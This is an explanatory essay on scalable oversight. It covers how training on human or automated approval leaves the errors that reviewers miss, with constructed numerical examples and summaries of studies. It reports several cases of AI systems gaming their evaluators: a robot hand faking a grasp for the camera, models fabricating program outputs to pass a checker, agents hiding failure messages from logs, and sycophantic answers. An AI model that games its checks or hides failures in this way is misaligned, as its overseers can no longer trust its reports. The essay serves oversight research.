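# Scalable oversight without ground truth: how human blind spots shape the errors that training leaves

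## What does it mean to train a system on judgements nobody can check?

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on work that their supervisors cannot fully check. Developers train today's language models partly on human ratings. People compare or score a model's outputs, and training shifts the model towards the kind of output they rated highly. This works as long as the raters can tell good work from bad. On harder tasks they often lack the expertise or time to do so, and they have no ground truth to consult, meaning a correct answer established independently of the ratings.

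Researchers worry that training under these conditions removes the errors reviewers notice and keeps, or even encourages, the ones they miss. The remaining errors may be harder to see, and there may be more of them, but either can be true without the other. For example, a system that makes half as many mistakes as its predecessor can still be harder to review if the mistakes it stopped making were the obvious ones.

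OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early case in which a simulated robot was trained to grasp an object, using human evaluators' choices between pairs of video clips of its behaviour. The robot learned to place its manipulator between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators had trouble judging depth from a flat picture, so the developers added thick white lines to the scene as a visual cue. DeepMind (2020), whose researchers had collaborated on the method, later wrote that the agent had learned to "fool" the evaluator. The agent didn't need a plan to deceive, as "fool" suggests, because training reinforced whatever behaviour the evaluators approved.

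### How ratings become training

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, set out the method, which now goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It has four steps, and they run in a loop:

1. The system produces outputs. In the 2017 experiments these were stretches of Atari play or of movement by simulated robots, in clips of one to two seconds.
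2. A person watches two clips and picks the better one, or calls a tie, or says that the two are impossible to compare.
3. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving every clip a score.
4. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the system so that its behaviour earns higher scores from the reward model. The new behaviour supplies the next clips.

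If the reward model gives clip A a total score of *a* and clip B a total score of *b*, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*b*). Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Chess ratings work in much the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the predicted chance that one beats the other.

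The reward model saves human time. Teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip took about 900 comparisons of video clips, less than an hour of one evaluator's time, while the robot gathered some 70 hours of simulated experience, most of which nobody watched. With a language model, people compare written answers instead of clips, and the reward model again does nearly all of the rating.

### Correctness, approval and the training signal

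In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish three quantities that are easily confused. True correctness, R*, is what the developers want. Establishing it usually takes several experts with no time limit, which is too expensive for large-scale training. Human approval, R-human, is the verdict of a human reviewer, typically one person with limited time. The training signal, R-train, is a cheap automatic substitute for that reviewer, and it is the only one of the three that training optimises.

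Their programming task shows how much these can differ. A program is correct in the sense of R* if it passes all the benchmark's tests for its problem, 34 on average. In a pilot study, reviewers wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so for R-train Wen and colleagues rewarded any program that passed the benchmark's two easiest tests. This crude signal had a correlation of 0.59 with the reviewers' verdicts, almost as high as the correlation between reviewers (0.63) and higher than that of true correctness (0.49).

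With three quantities, errors can arise in two places, and each needs a different fix. One is that the reward model can fail to match the ratings. Christiano and colleagues saw this in the video game Pong when they collected all their comparisons at the start of training. The system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless volleys. The labels came from a program that knew the real score, so every label was right and the error was entirely in the reward model. Collecting new comparisons throughout training fixed the problem.

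The robot hand was the other kind of failure, in which evaluators approve of incorrect behaviour. A reward model that predicted their judgements perfectly would still have scored the hovering hand highly. Changing what the evaluators could see helped, whereas more comparisons from the same camera angle would only have confirmed the high score.

### Random and systematic error

Christiano and colleagues allowed for one kind of human error, a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. If a careful rater would prefer clip A with probability *P*, the real rater prefers it with probability 0.9*P* + 0.05. This is above one half whenever *P* is, so the noise weakens a preference without reversing it, and collecting more ratings averages it out. When one clip is obviously better, such a rater picks the wrong one 5% of the time, but a majority of three raters who err independently is wrong less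 than 1% of the time.

The hand does not fit this model, because if every evaluator watches from the same camera, they are likely to all make the same mistake. Collecting more of their votes then gives a more precise estimate of the wrong answer. This kind of error is systematic, meaning that it recurs under the same conditions, so repeating the judgement does not average it away. A blind spot is a class of errors that a reviewer predictably lets through.

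Camera angles are a fairly benign source of blind spots. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists others that visual aids like the white lines can't fix, including limited attention, cognitive biases, flaws in reasoning and moral blind spots. Wen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people reviewing text approved flawed answers because the answers were assertive, flattering or long.

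The standard versions of the simulated robot tasks used in the 2017 experiments penalise large torques, the twisting forces at the joints. Christiano and colleagues removed this penalty because raters can't see torque in a video. That was reasonable for testing the algorithm, but it means that their comparison between human ratings and the "true" reward leaves out a fault that every rater would have missed.

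### Answers that do not exist and answers out of reach

"Nobody can check" covers two situations. In some cases there is no correct answer, and well-informed people would go on disagreeing however long they looked. In others, a correct answer exists but the reviewer cannot reach it in time. The reading task that Wen and colleagues used is an example of the second situation. Reviewers had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the answer key came from three to five people with no time limit. AISI's agenda assumes an "in-theory knowable ground truth" throughout, even where nobody can discern it at once. Some such assumption is necessary to talk about hidden errors, because an error has to be measured against something. Where no correct answer exists, a system can still learn to please its raters, but it makes little sense to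 count its mistakes.

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) follow the AI researcher Jan Leike in placing tasks on a scale from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a mathematical result, has clear criteria for success. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lacks them, and reasonable experts may disagree about the outcome.

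The other scale runs from easy to hard to supervise, and it depends on how well people judge a task rather than on whether the criteria can be written down. Nobody can write down the rule for telling whether a photograph contains a bus, which makes the task fuzzy, but people do it reliably. On tasks that are hard to supervise, human judgement is systematically flawed. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium through which light supposedly travelled. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted it without supporting evidence, until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led them to abandon it.

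How clearly a question is defined and how reliably people can judge the answer are different things, though they are easy to confuse. Whether a program passes 34 tests is a very clearly defined question, but a reviewer with ten minutes and two or three simple tests can still get it wrong. The worst case is what Bowkis and colleagues call a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, which has no clear criteria and which people misjudge in a consistent direction. They have in mind AI agents that do safety research, where nobody can safely release an advanced system just to see whether it misbehaves.

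Several families of methods try to make supervision work on such tasks. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. Training rewards each system for exposing flaws in the other's argument, and the hope is that this will reveal flaws the judge could not find alone. Recursive oversight splits a judgement into smaller ones, or gives the reviewer help from AI, and repeats this at each level. In one version, people train an assistant to write critiques, then use those critiques when they rate the main model's work. Weak supervision trains a stronger model on the reviewer's labels, mistakes included, without making the reviewer any more capable. *A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models* (2024) summarises a set-up in which a smaller language model supplies imperfect labels for a larger one, in the hope that the larger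 model will learn the task without the mistakes.

### Measuring errors that reviewers do not see

An error that reviewers never notice doesn't show up in their ratings, so it is hard to study. Experimenters can get around this by choosing a task for which they have an answer key and the reviewers do not. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave this idea its usual form and named it "sandwiching" in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). Researchers choose a task at which a model is more capable than some people and less capable than others, then look for ways to help the less capable people reproduce the judgements of the more capable ones. For example, people who cannot program might try to train a coding model to the standard that expert engineers would reach, or people fluent only in English might try to train a model to translate into French to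 an expert standard, using only a dictionary.

The experts and their data have to stay out of the training, and the experts only assess the results at the end. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes this as two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts work on the model until they are convinced that it performs well. In the outer loop, the experts check whether the non-experts are right, and the researchers revise the method and repeat the process. The aim is a method dependable enough that the inner loop succeeds on the first attempt, without experts to check the result.

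In their own simplified trial, participants answered multiple-choice questions with the help of a chat assistant that often made mistakes and that they could neither inspect nor retrain. The questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions up to professional level, and QuALITY, which asks about short stories of around 5,000 words. Each story takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had only five minutes. On MMLU, individuals scored 57% alone and 75% with the assistant, while the assistant by itself reached 66% at best. On QuALITY, the corresponding figures were 49%, 77% and 67%. Published estimates of expert accuracy are 90% on MMLU and 93.5% on QuALITY.

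So people working with an unreliable model can do better than either could alone, though the groups were tiny (five people per task, with one unusually strong performer removed from each). Bowman and colleagues also departed from the design by showing participants the correct answer after every question, so that they could learn which strategies worked. A reviewer on a task without an answer key doesn't get this feedback and has to decide unaided when to trust a strategy.

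The time limit on QuALITY is an easy way to create non-experts, because anyone with too little time is one. Wen and colleagues also used a time limit. With an answer key, experimenters can record whether each output is right and whether the reviewer accepted it. The share of outputs that are wrong measures the amount of error. The false positive rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers accept, measures how visible the errors are. Experimenters can then tell a change in the amount of error from a change in its visibility. Bowkis and colleagues suggest extending the approach to fuzzier work by using research problems that people solved after a model's training data ends.

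Tasks with answer keys are unrepresentative. A task usually has a key because experts could agree on the answer, so these tasks tend to be more clear-cut. Bowman and colleagues also concede that multiple-choice questions are common on the web, so their model had to some extent been trained on the format they tested. They expect oversight to matter most on work unlike anything in training.

In an appendix, Cotra takes up the harder case, where a model outperforms every human at a fuzzy task and no better reference remains. She conjectures, while saying she is unsure, that if similar tools help weaker people match stronger ones across several domains and skill levels, there is no particular reason for them to fail once the model becomes slightly better than the best humans. This seems reasonable for a small step, but a large one is an extrapolation nobody can check, since, as Bowkis and colleagues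 point out, one cannot directly measure how well training carries over to a task on which one cannot evaluate performance. A commenter on Cotra's post thought the most likely failure by far was a system that looks good to its supervisors without being good. Cotra broadly agreed that this was a major problem to watch for, but expected that attempts at sandwiching could help produce the ideas needed to solve it.

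The experts who write the answer key can also be wrong. The false positive rate in this kind of study counts only the errors that the experts caught and the reviewers missed. If both groups share an error, it goes into the key as a correct answer. For example, if leading physicists had been the experts in a sandwiching experiment in 1880, participants would have lost marks for doubting the aether.

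## Why would optimisation collect errors where reviewers cannot see them?

When a model is trained on reviewers' approval, the kinds of output that reviewers approve more often become more common. Bowkis and colleagues expect this to leave the mistakes of AI research agents concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch, and they think the reviewed work might even contain more errors than comparable human research. They argue for both claims but don't measure either. Simple algebra suggests that the concentration can arise under very weak conditions, while an increase in the total number of errors requires much stronger ones.

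### What approval does to each kind of output

Developers who train a model on a reward usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The usual measure of that distance is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. To calculate it, divide each output's new probability by its old one, take the logarithm, and average over the outputs of the new model. The result is zero if nothing has changed. Training then aims for the highest possible value of

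average reward − β × KL divergence

where a larger β makes it more expensive to move away. If the starting model gives an output *y* with probability *p*(*y*), and *y* earns the reward *r*(*y*), the best solution gives it with a probability proportional to

*p*(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*) / β).

This follows because, at the optimum, moving a little probability from one output to another brings no gain. The reward minus β times the logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability must therefore be the same for every output, and solving for the new probability gives the exponential. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) treats this reweighting as an idealised form of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

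If the reward is the logarithm of *a*, the probability that a reviewer approves the output, the exponential simplifies to *a* to the power *k*, where *k* = 1/β, and the weight of each output becomes *p* × *a*^*k*. When *k* is a whole number, training gives the same mix of outputs as keeping only those that *k* reviewers with the same blind spots all approve. For example, *k* = 5 corresponds to approval by five such reviewers. A higher *k* means more optimisation pressure. The logarithm only simplifies the formula, since any reward that rises with approval favours the same kinds of output in the same order.

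### A constructed example

As an invented example, suppose 60% of a starting model's outputs are correct, 30% contain errors that reviewers usually notice (visible errors), and 10% contain errors that they usually miss (hidden errors). In both cases below, reviewers approve 10% of the outputs with visible errors. In Case A, they approve 95% of correct outputs and 90% of those with hidden errors. In Case B, they approve 90% of correct outputs and 97% of those with hidden errors, perhaps because the correct answers include awkward qualifications that the false ones lack.

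| *k* | Case A: correct | Case A: visible errors | Case A: hidden errors | Case B: correct | Case B: visible errors | Case B: hidden errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | 60% | 30% | 10% | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 1 | 82.6% | 4.3% | 13.0% | 81.0% | 4.5% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 86.6% | 0.5% | 12.9% | 83.3% | 0.5% | 16.1% |
| 5 | 88.7% | 0.0% | 11.3% | 80.5% | 0.0% | 19.5% |
| 20 | 94.7% | 0.0% | 5.3% | 57.3% | 0.0% | 42.7% |
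| 50 | 98.9% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 12.4% | 0.0% | 87.6% |

In Case A the model keeps improving. At *k* = 1 it makes fewer than half as many errors as before, but the share of errors that are hidden has risen from 25% to 75%. At *k* = 5, 88.7% of outputs are correct and nearly all the remaining errors are hidden. The reviewers are as careful as before, but the false positive rate rises from 30% to 70% and then to 90% solely because the mix of errors has changed.

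Hidden errors also rise at first as a share of all outputs, from 10% to 13%. As visible errors disappear, both hidden errors and correct outputs take their place, and hidden errors don't fall back below 10% until *k* is about 8. So a person who relies on review to catch mistakes could at first be left with more uncaught ones per hundred outputs, even though the model is clearly improving.

Case B starts almost the same. Correct outputs rise to about 83% at *k* = 2, then fall to 57% at *k* = 20 and 12% at *k* = 50. Approval keeps rising, from 67% at the start to 91%, 93% and 96% at those three points. A developer who could see only the approval figures could not tell that correctness had peaked, and would have no reason to stop there.

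The reviewers in Case B need only be slightly fooled. If they compared a hidden error with a correct output and chose according to the formula that reward models use, they would pick the error 52% of the time (0.97 / (0.97 + 0.90)). This is barely worse than tossing a coin, but each increase in *k* multiplies the error's small advantage again.

The same effect can arise without further training, when developers have the model write *n* answers and keep the one that the reward model scores highest (best-of-*n*). Suppose a reward model has learned the approval rates of Case B exactly, so it always scores a hidden error above a correct answer. Best-of-*n* then selects a hidden error whenever there is at least one among the *n* answers. The chance of ending up with a correct answer falls from 72% for *n* = 2 to 59% for *n* = 5 and 12% for *n* = 20.

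In general, optimisation multiplies the ratio between two kinds of output by the ratio of their approval rates, raised to the power *k*. Errors therefore concentrate where reviewers cannot see them as long as reviewers approve hidden errors more often than visible ones, which is true by definition, regardless of how they treat correct outputs. The overall share of errors rises only if reviewers approve some errors more often than correct outputs. Even then, the share in Case B stays below its starting level of 40% until *k* is above 18.

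### Approval as a target

Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In a 2018 paper, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant classified the ways this happens. Aouad and colleagues count overoptimisation as an extreme form of the law, and use the word for the range in which raising a proxy (the measurable stand-in for what one wants) further makes the real objective worse. Case B is in that range from about *k* = 2. Case A never enters it, because approval remains a decent guide to whether an output is correct, though it loses its value as a guide to the errors that remain.

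Joar Skalse and colleagues (2022) called a proxy unhackable if the true reward can never fall when the proxy rises. Aouad and colleagues describe this condition as very restrictive because, except in trivial cases, it requires the proxy and the true reward to rank all possible models in the same order.

Even Case A fails this test. A model that gave 55% correct outputs and 45% hidden errors would win approval 93% of the time, against 69% for the starting model, while being right less often. The optimum in the table is far from such a model, so hackability shows only that approval can rise while accuracy falls. Whether this happens in training depends on the penalty, the starting model and the path the algorithm takes from there.

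### The overoptimisation curves

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton made the best-known measurements of overoptimisation in *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* (2023). They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human annotators, trained proxy reward models of various sizes on its preferences, and then optimised against the proxies. According to Aouad and colleagues, the gold reward at first rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence and later declined. The review *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) reproduces the curves for best-of-*n* and for reinforcement learning. For both methods, it takes the gap between the optimised reward model's score and the reference model's score as the degree of overoptimisation.

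Gao and colleagues also varied the amount of preference data, but found no simple law for its effect. Aouad and colleagues propose that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of log *M* or *K*, whichever is smaller, where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and *K* is the permitted KL divergence. Developers leave improvements unused if *K* is well below log *M*, and risk overoptimising if it is well above. Because the gain depends on the logarithm of *M*, adding data helps slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise the limit set by the data by only about 41%.

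Their experiments used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000, then selected the best of up to 8,192 answers to each test question. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log *M* accounted for 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, while a straight line in *M* accounted for only 57.1%. Log *M* without the square root did almost as well, at 99.0%, so the conclusion that returns diminish steeply is safer than the exact formula. The trend also held when they replaced best-of-*n* with the exponential weighting described above, and when they added enough noise to the preferences to change 33.6% of the labels.

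I think these curves are less direct evidence about human oversight than people often assume. The gold model in such an experiment both supplies the preferences and determines how good the results are, so by construction it has no blind spot. The curves measure how well a proxy agrees with the gold model it imitates, and that agreement declines at high optimisation pressure.

Fresh comparisons repair this kind of failure, as they did in Pong. But if the preferences come from reviewers with the approval rates of Case B, even unlimited data would produce a perfect model of approval, and correctness would still fall from *k* = 2 onwards.

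The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the common advice to test the final system with held-out human judgements, among other checks, because a high reward-model score is not enough. These judgements catch a reward model that has drifted from its raters, but if the new raters have the same blind spot as the old ones, they will approve the same errors.

### The label-noise objection

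Neural networks can learn from very inaccurate labels. A network trained to read handwritten digits still performed well when its data had twenty randomly drawn labels for every correct one. One might therefore expect flawed human ratings to reduce performance slightly and do no other harm.

The digit result holds only if the right label is at least slightly more common than the most common wrong one. Labels drawn at random meet this condition because they fall about equally often on every digit, so adding the correct labels makes the right digit the most common. The condition fails in a blind spot, where the most common label is wrong.

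Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces human ratings with an automatic checker, such as a set of program tests or an answer key. It is a good setting for testing the objection because experimenters can corrupt the checker while keeping a correct one for comparison. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of checker errors. Suppose a checker accepts a share *f* of wrong outputs and rejects a share *m* of correct ones, both at random. Correct outputs then earn 1 − *m* on average and wrong ones earn *f*, so the difference that drives learning shrinks from 1 to 1 − *f* − *m*. As long as this difference stays above zero, the reward still favours correct outputs on average, but less strongly.

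In one study in the survey, the experimenters flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, which cuts the difference to 0.2. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. A Llama model of similar size, though, collapsed with 30% of rewards flipped. On the whole, the objection is right about random errors, and it fits the algebra above. A checker that errs at random accepts every kind of wrong output equally often, so there are no hidden errors for training to favour.

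Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random checker errors with checker errors that a model can learn to trigger. They trained two models to add and subtract decimal numbers. With an accurate checker, the models improved from about 20% correct to about 90%. Random errors delayed learning but had little effect on the final result. The researchers then made the checker accept any answer close enough to the true one. The models still improved, but their progress stalled below the level reached with the accurate checker. By about step 50, the checker accepted nearly all of their remaining errors, as Case A predicts.

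The damage was worse in two further runs, where the checker accepted any answer containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model opened its answers with it and then did mostly sound arithmetic. When the word was "python", the model wrote something resembling a program and then made up the program's output, for example −33.054 where the correct answer was 79.637. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", against 85.6% with a clean checker.

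Egashira and colleagues trace the difference to how often the starting model shows the rewarded behaviour and whether that behaviour tends to go with correct answers. The checker's overall error rate predicted the results of training poorly. When they halved the range of near-misses the checker accepted, so that it covered only one side of the true answer, the checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but training came out worse.

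Rejecting correct answers was less harmful. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and its arithmetic then improved, though later than usual.

### Outputs and ways of working

The "python" run also shows a weakness in the algebra. That checker never scored a wrong answer above a right one, since both got full marks. By the rule above, the total error rate should therefore not have risen, but it rose from about 80% to over 99%.

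The formula assumes that training can make correct outputs more common individually. But when a model can't yet do the arithmetic reliably, training can only make attempts more common, and some of those fail. The model can try to solve the problem, which earns a reward only when the attempt succeeds, or it can write fake code, which hides the error and earns a reward every time. The reward for fake code should therefore be compared with the average reward for honest attempts, including failed ones, rather than with the reward for a correct answer.

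In Case A of the constructed example, reviewers favour correct outputs. If the model can't tell its correct answers from its visible errors, training can only make honest attempts as a whole more or less common, and their reward is the average over successes and failures. Correct outputs then fall from 60% to 46% at *k* = 2 and to 14% at *k* = 5. Reviewers who prefer the truth whenever they see it therefore provide some protection against a net rise in errors, but only on tasks the model can learn to do. On tasks beyond its abilities, an error that reliably passes review can earn more reward than an honest attempt that often fails.

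### Errors that nobody planted

Egashira and colleagues inserted their errors on purpose, whereas Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied an existing flaw in MBPP, a widely used set of short programming tasks. MBPP has about three tests per task, and some wrong programs pass them. An extended version has about 105 tests per task. Zhang trained copies of the same small model on the same 250 tasks, using the original tests to reward some copies and the additional tests to reward others, and registered the main hypotheses and analyses in advance.

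The weak tests did reward wrong programs. On the tasks that Zhang had flagged as leaky before training, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the additional tests, against 2.1% on the other tasks. An audit of all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed found that about 48% were actually wrong. Many of the rest failed because of defects in the additional tests. Yet on new tasks, the models trained on the weak tests were only 0.2 percentage points behind, with a statistical bound of 0.75 points on the difference.

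The share of rewarded programs that failed the additional tests barely changed during training, from 14.5% in the first quarter to 15.2% in the last. Untrained models already made the same mistakes. Zhang concludes that training selected existing errors and did not teach new ones.

The algebra predicts a flat share for a pass/fail test. A wrong program that passes gets the same reward as a correct one, so the ratio between them stays constant as failing programs become rarer. Zhang's result is evidence against the idea that every leak in a reward grows until it ruins the model. It provides little evidence about Case B, because people can prefer a wrong answer, while a fixed test can't score a wrong program above a correct one. Wen and colleagues' study with human reviewers is more relevant to that case. Zhang's training was also mild, at 400 steps on models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters,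 and improved results on new MBPP tasks by less than 3 points.

### Whether the model produces the hidden errors at all

In the formula, an output that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero, however much reviewers would have liked it. Actual training is even more limited, because it can only reinforce outputs that the model produces during training. The result of the constructed example therefore depends heavily on the assumption of 10% hidden errors.

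Experiments suggest that models discover a judge's errors unevenly and partly by luck. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers planted eight biases in an AI judge. Models in training exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, and never exploited the other two. In another study, ten runs differed only in their random seed, and five collapsed, mostly into giving empty answers that the judge accepted. Egashira and colleagues found that rare behaviours that tended to go with wrong answers usually disappeared before they could become common.

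To exploit a checker, a model must also be capable of producing errors that fool it, so the problem might grow as models improve. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a checker without an answer key rejected 68% of wrong answers from weaker models but only 17% from stronger ones. The study involved no training, so it shows that stronger models' errors were harder to catch, but not how much optimisation would add to that difficulty.

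The approval rates in the example also stay fixed, which is more realistic for a program than for a person. Reviewers who learn about a blind spot can start checking for it, as the developers of the robot hand did with their white lines. Hidden and visible errors are also unrelated in the example, although they may have a common cause. If a model misreads a question, the mistake might be visible in one answer and hidden in the next, and training that corrects the misreading would remove both. If the two kinds of error have separate causes, punishing the visible ones does nothing about the hidden ones.

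## Which errors do reviewers miss, and do several reviewers miss the same ones?

The approval rates in the constructed example were assumptions. In practice, which errors get through depends on why reviewers miss them. Reviewers may be unable to observe an error, have no time to look for it, or lack the knowledge to recognise it. Even with all three, they can misjudge an answer because of a bias. These causes call for different remedies. For example, a second camera helps a reviewer who can't see what a robot hand is doing, but it doesn't help one who sees the mistake and excuses it because of a bias.

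### Errors that reviewers cannot observe

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse RLHF under partial observability, where the evaluator sees only part of what happened, such as a log file. The evaluator forms a belief about the rest and rates the behaviour by how good it would be on average if that belief were right. Standard RLHF treats these ratings as if the evaluator had seen everything, so even with unlimited data it trains the system to look as good as possible to the evaluator, which sometimes means performing worse than it could.

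In Lang and colleagues' main example, an AI agent tries to install software. A failed installation normally produces an error message, but the agent can redirect the message to where nobody sees it. An evaluator who sees no error can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or left the system untouched. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an untouched system is worth 0, an openly failed installation −5, and a hidden failure −6, because the user also loses the error message. If the evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that an empty log hides a failure, they rate it at −1.2. This is better than the −5 for an open failure, so training favours hiding the message, although that leaves the user worse off. Training stops favouring it only if the evaluator puts the chance of a hidden failure above 83%. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the agent makes the evaluator overestimate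 its performance.

They also describe overjustification, where the system gives up too much value to correct an underestimate. Suppose a successful installation is worth 10 but leaves such a short log that the evaluator thinks success is only 50% likely and rates it at 5. The agent could instead fill the log with thousands of lines of detail, which would prove that the installation worked but waste the user's time and reduce the value to 8. The evaluator would correctly rate this at 8, so training would favour the cluttered log, even though it is worth 2 less to the user.

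Lang and colleagues prove that, when the same events always produce the same observations, at least one of these failures must occur whenever RLHF arrives at a system that is worse than the best possible one. The proof uses the fact that a system's apparent value minus its true value equals the evaluator's average overestimate minus their average underestimate. The system RLHF prefers looks at least as good as the best one but is actually worse, so this difference must be larger for it. That requires a larger average overestimate or a smaller average underestimate. When verdicts are simply "right" or "wrong", the average overestimate is the share of all outputs that are wrong but accepted, which equals the error rate multiplied by the false positive rate.

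The theorem describes an idealised evaluator rather than how people actually behave. An evaluator who knew exactly how the system acts and reasoned perfectly would make no such errors on average, because they could work out the system's typical results without the log. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling the evaluator's beliefs explicitly and correcting for them. This improved performance in small experiments, but it requires knowing what the evaluator believes. In some cases, even unlimited ratings leave the true values ambiguous.

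AI overseers caught almost every error in an experiment where the evidence was visible. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had five language models accept or reject restaurant recommendations, some of which violated one of the user's requirements. The material always included a customer review that exposed the violation. The overseers rejected 99.3% of the wrong recommendations when these came without an explanation, and 100% when they came with the most detailed account of supposed checks. But the accounts made some overseers too suspicious. In the worst case, the share of correct recommendations that a model rejected rose from 58% to 96%. Because the evidence was always visible, we can't conclude much from this experiment about errors that reviewers can't see.

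### Too little time or knowledge

The reviewers in Wen and colleagues' reading task had three minutes per answer, so they would usually miss an error that takes twenty minutes to confirm. More time helps only if the reviewer knows what to look for. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested people on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. In one question, people chose the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" from two options that differed in a single word, *klaku* or *krixa*. Someone who knows no Lojban would have no reason to prefer either, however long they studied the sentences.

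Each question had two options, so guessing would score about 50%. In the first of two experiments, participants scored 55% before they got any help. In the second, ten people who could search the web but had no AI assistance scored 73%. The groups also differed in recruitment and pay, so search doesn't explain the whole gap, but it suggests that time and good sources can make up for some missing knowledge.

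### Agreeable, assertive and long answers

Evidence that raters favour certain styles goes back at least to 2023, when Tom Hosking and colleagues varied how assertively models phrased their answers and found that people noticed fewer factual errors in the assertive versions. That year, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues also studied sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), they labelled the features of answers in a public dataset of human preferences and found that people tended to prefer answers that matched their own beliefs.

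Newer results are more mixed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* also examines three such collections and finds that the preferred answers were only somewhat more validating on average. Ties were common, and the difference was often largest where agreement was appropriate. A rater who prefers an answer that agrees with a true claim isn't making a mistake, so the overall preference for agreement overstates the bias.

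Direct experiments also disagree. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI system, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants rated a more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable than the standard version, without knowing which one they had used. People in the first experiment were choosing a conversation partner, while those in the second were discussing decisions, which may explain part of the difference.

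These experiments measured what people like, so they don't give a false positive rate. But under strong optimisation, even a slight preference can do great damage, as in Case B of the constructed example.

In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) lengthened answers with harmless padding to measure how much this biased AI judges. The bias was 0.55 on their measure for the smallest judge and about 0.13 for a group of stronger ones. The stronger judges still had biases, and one of them changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places.

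### Checking an answer one has already seen

Reviewers who know that an AI system is usually right are at risk of two biases. Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and overlook contrary information, and confirmation bias is the more general tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. Recchia and colleagues looked for both in existing data and in two experiments of their own.

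They began with data from Bowman and colleagues, whose participants had beaten both their own unaided score and the model's. On the MMLU exam questions, participants who ended up with the right answer had exchanged an average of 4.5 messages with the model, compared with 5.6 for those who ended up wrong. Participants did best when they sent no messages. Harder questions presumably led to longer conversations, so this doesn't show that questioning the model did harm. But it fits a simple strategy of answering when you know the answer and otherwise going along with the model.

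By a rough calculation, this strategy could account for the participants' whole gain without anyone catching the model in a mistake. Suppose participants know the answers to 43% of the questions and guess among four options on the rest. Alone they would score 57%, as Bowman's participants did. If they trust the model on everything they don't know, and it is right on 66% of those questions, they would score 81%, more than the 75% that participants achieved with the model. The 81% is likely too high, because the model was probably less accurate on questions that people found hard. The strategy no longer improves on the model's own answers once the model can correctly answer every question its reviewers can.

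This explanation doesn't apply to the short stories in QuALITY, where participants had no time to read the text and would rarely have known the answer in advance. Recchia and colleagues found no link between conversation length and accuracy on QuALITY. Bowman's gain on that task remains some evidence that people can get more out of an unreliable model than they would by simply trusting it.

#### Study 1: questioning the model

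In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-option questions. They gave an initial answer, talked to GPT-3.5, and then gave a final answer. When asked directly, the model was right on exactly three of each person's four questions. Half the participants also read arguments that a model had written for each of the two answers.

Participants improved from 55% to 71%, but would have scored 75% by always accepting the model's direct answer. The average conceals two very different situations:

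| | Model right (576 answers) | Model wrong (192 answers) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always accept the model's answer | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Participants after talking to the model | about 82% | 37.5% | 71% |

The figures for participants follow from the overall score and the 72 cases in which they answered correctly when the model's direct answer was wrong. Compared with always accepting the model's direct answer, participants gained about 9 percentage points by rejecting wrong answers and lost about 13 by rejecting right ones.

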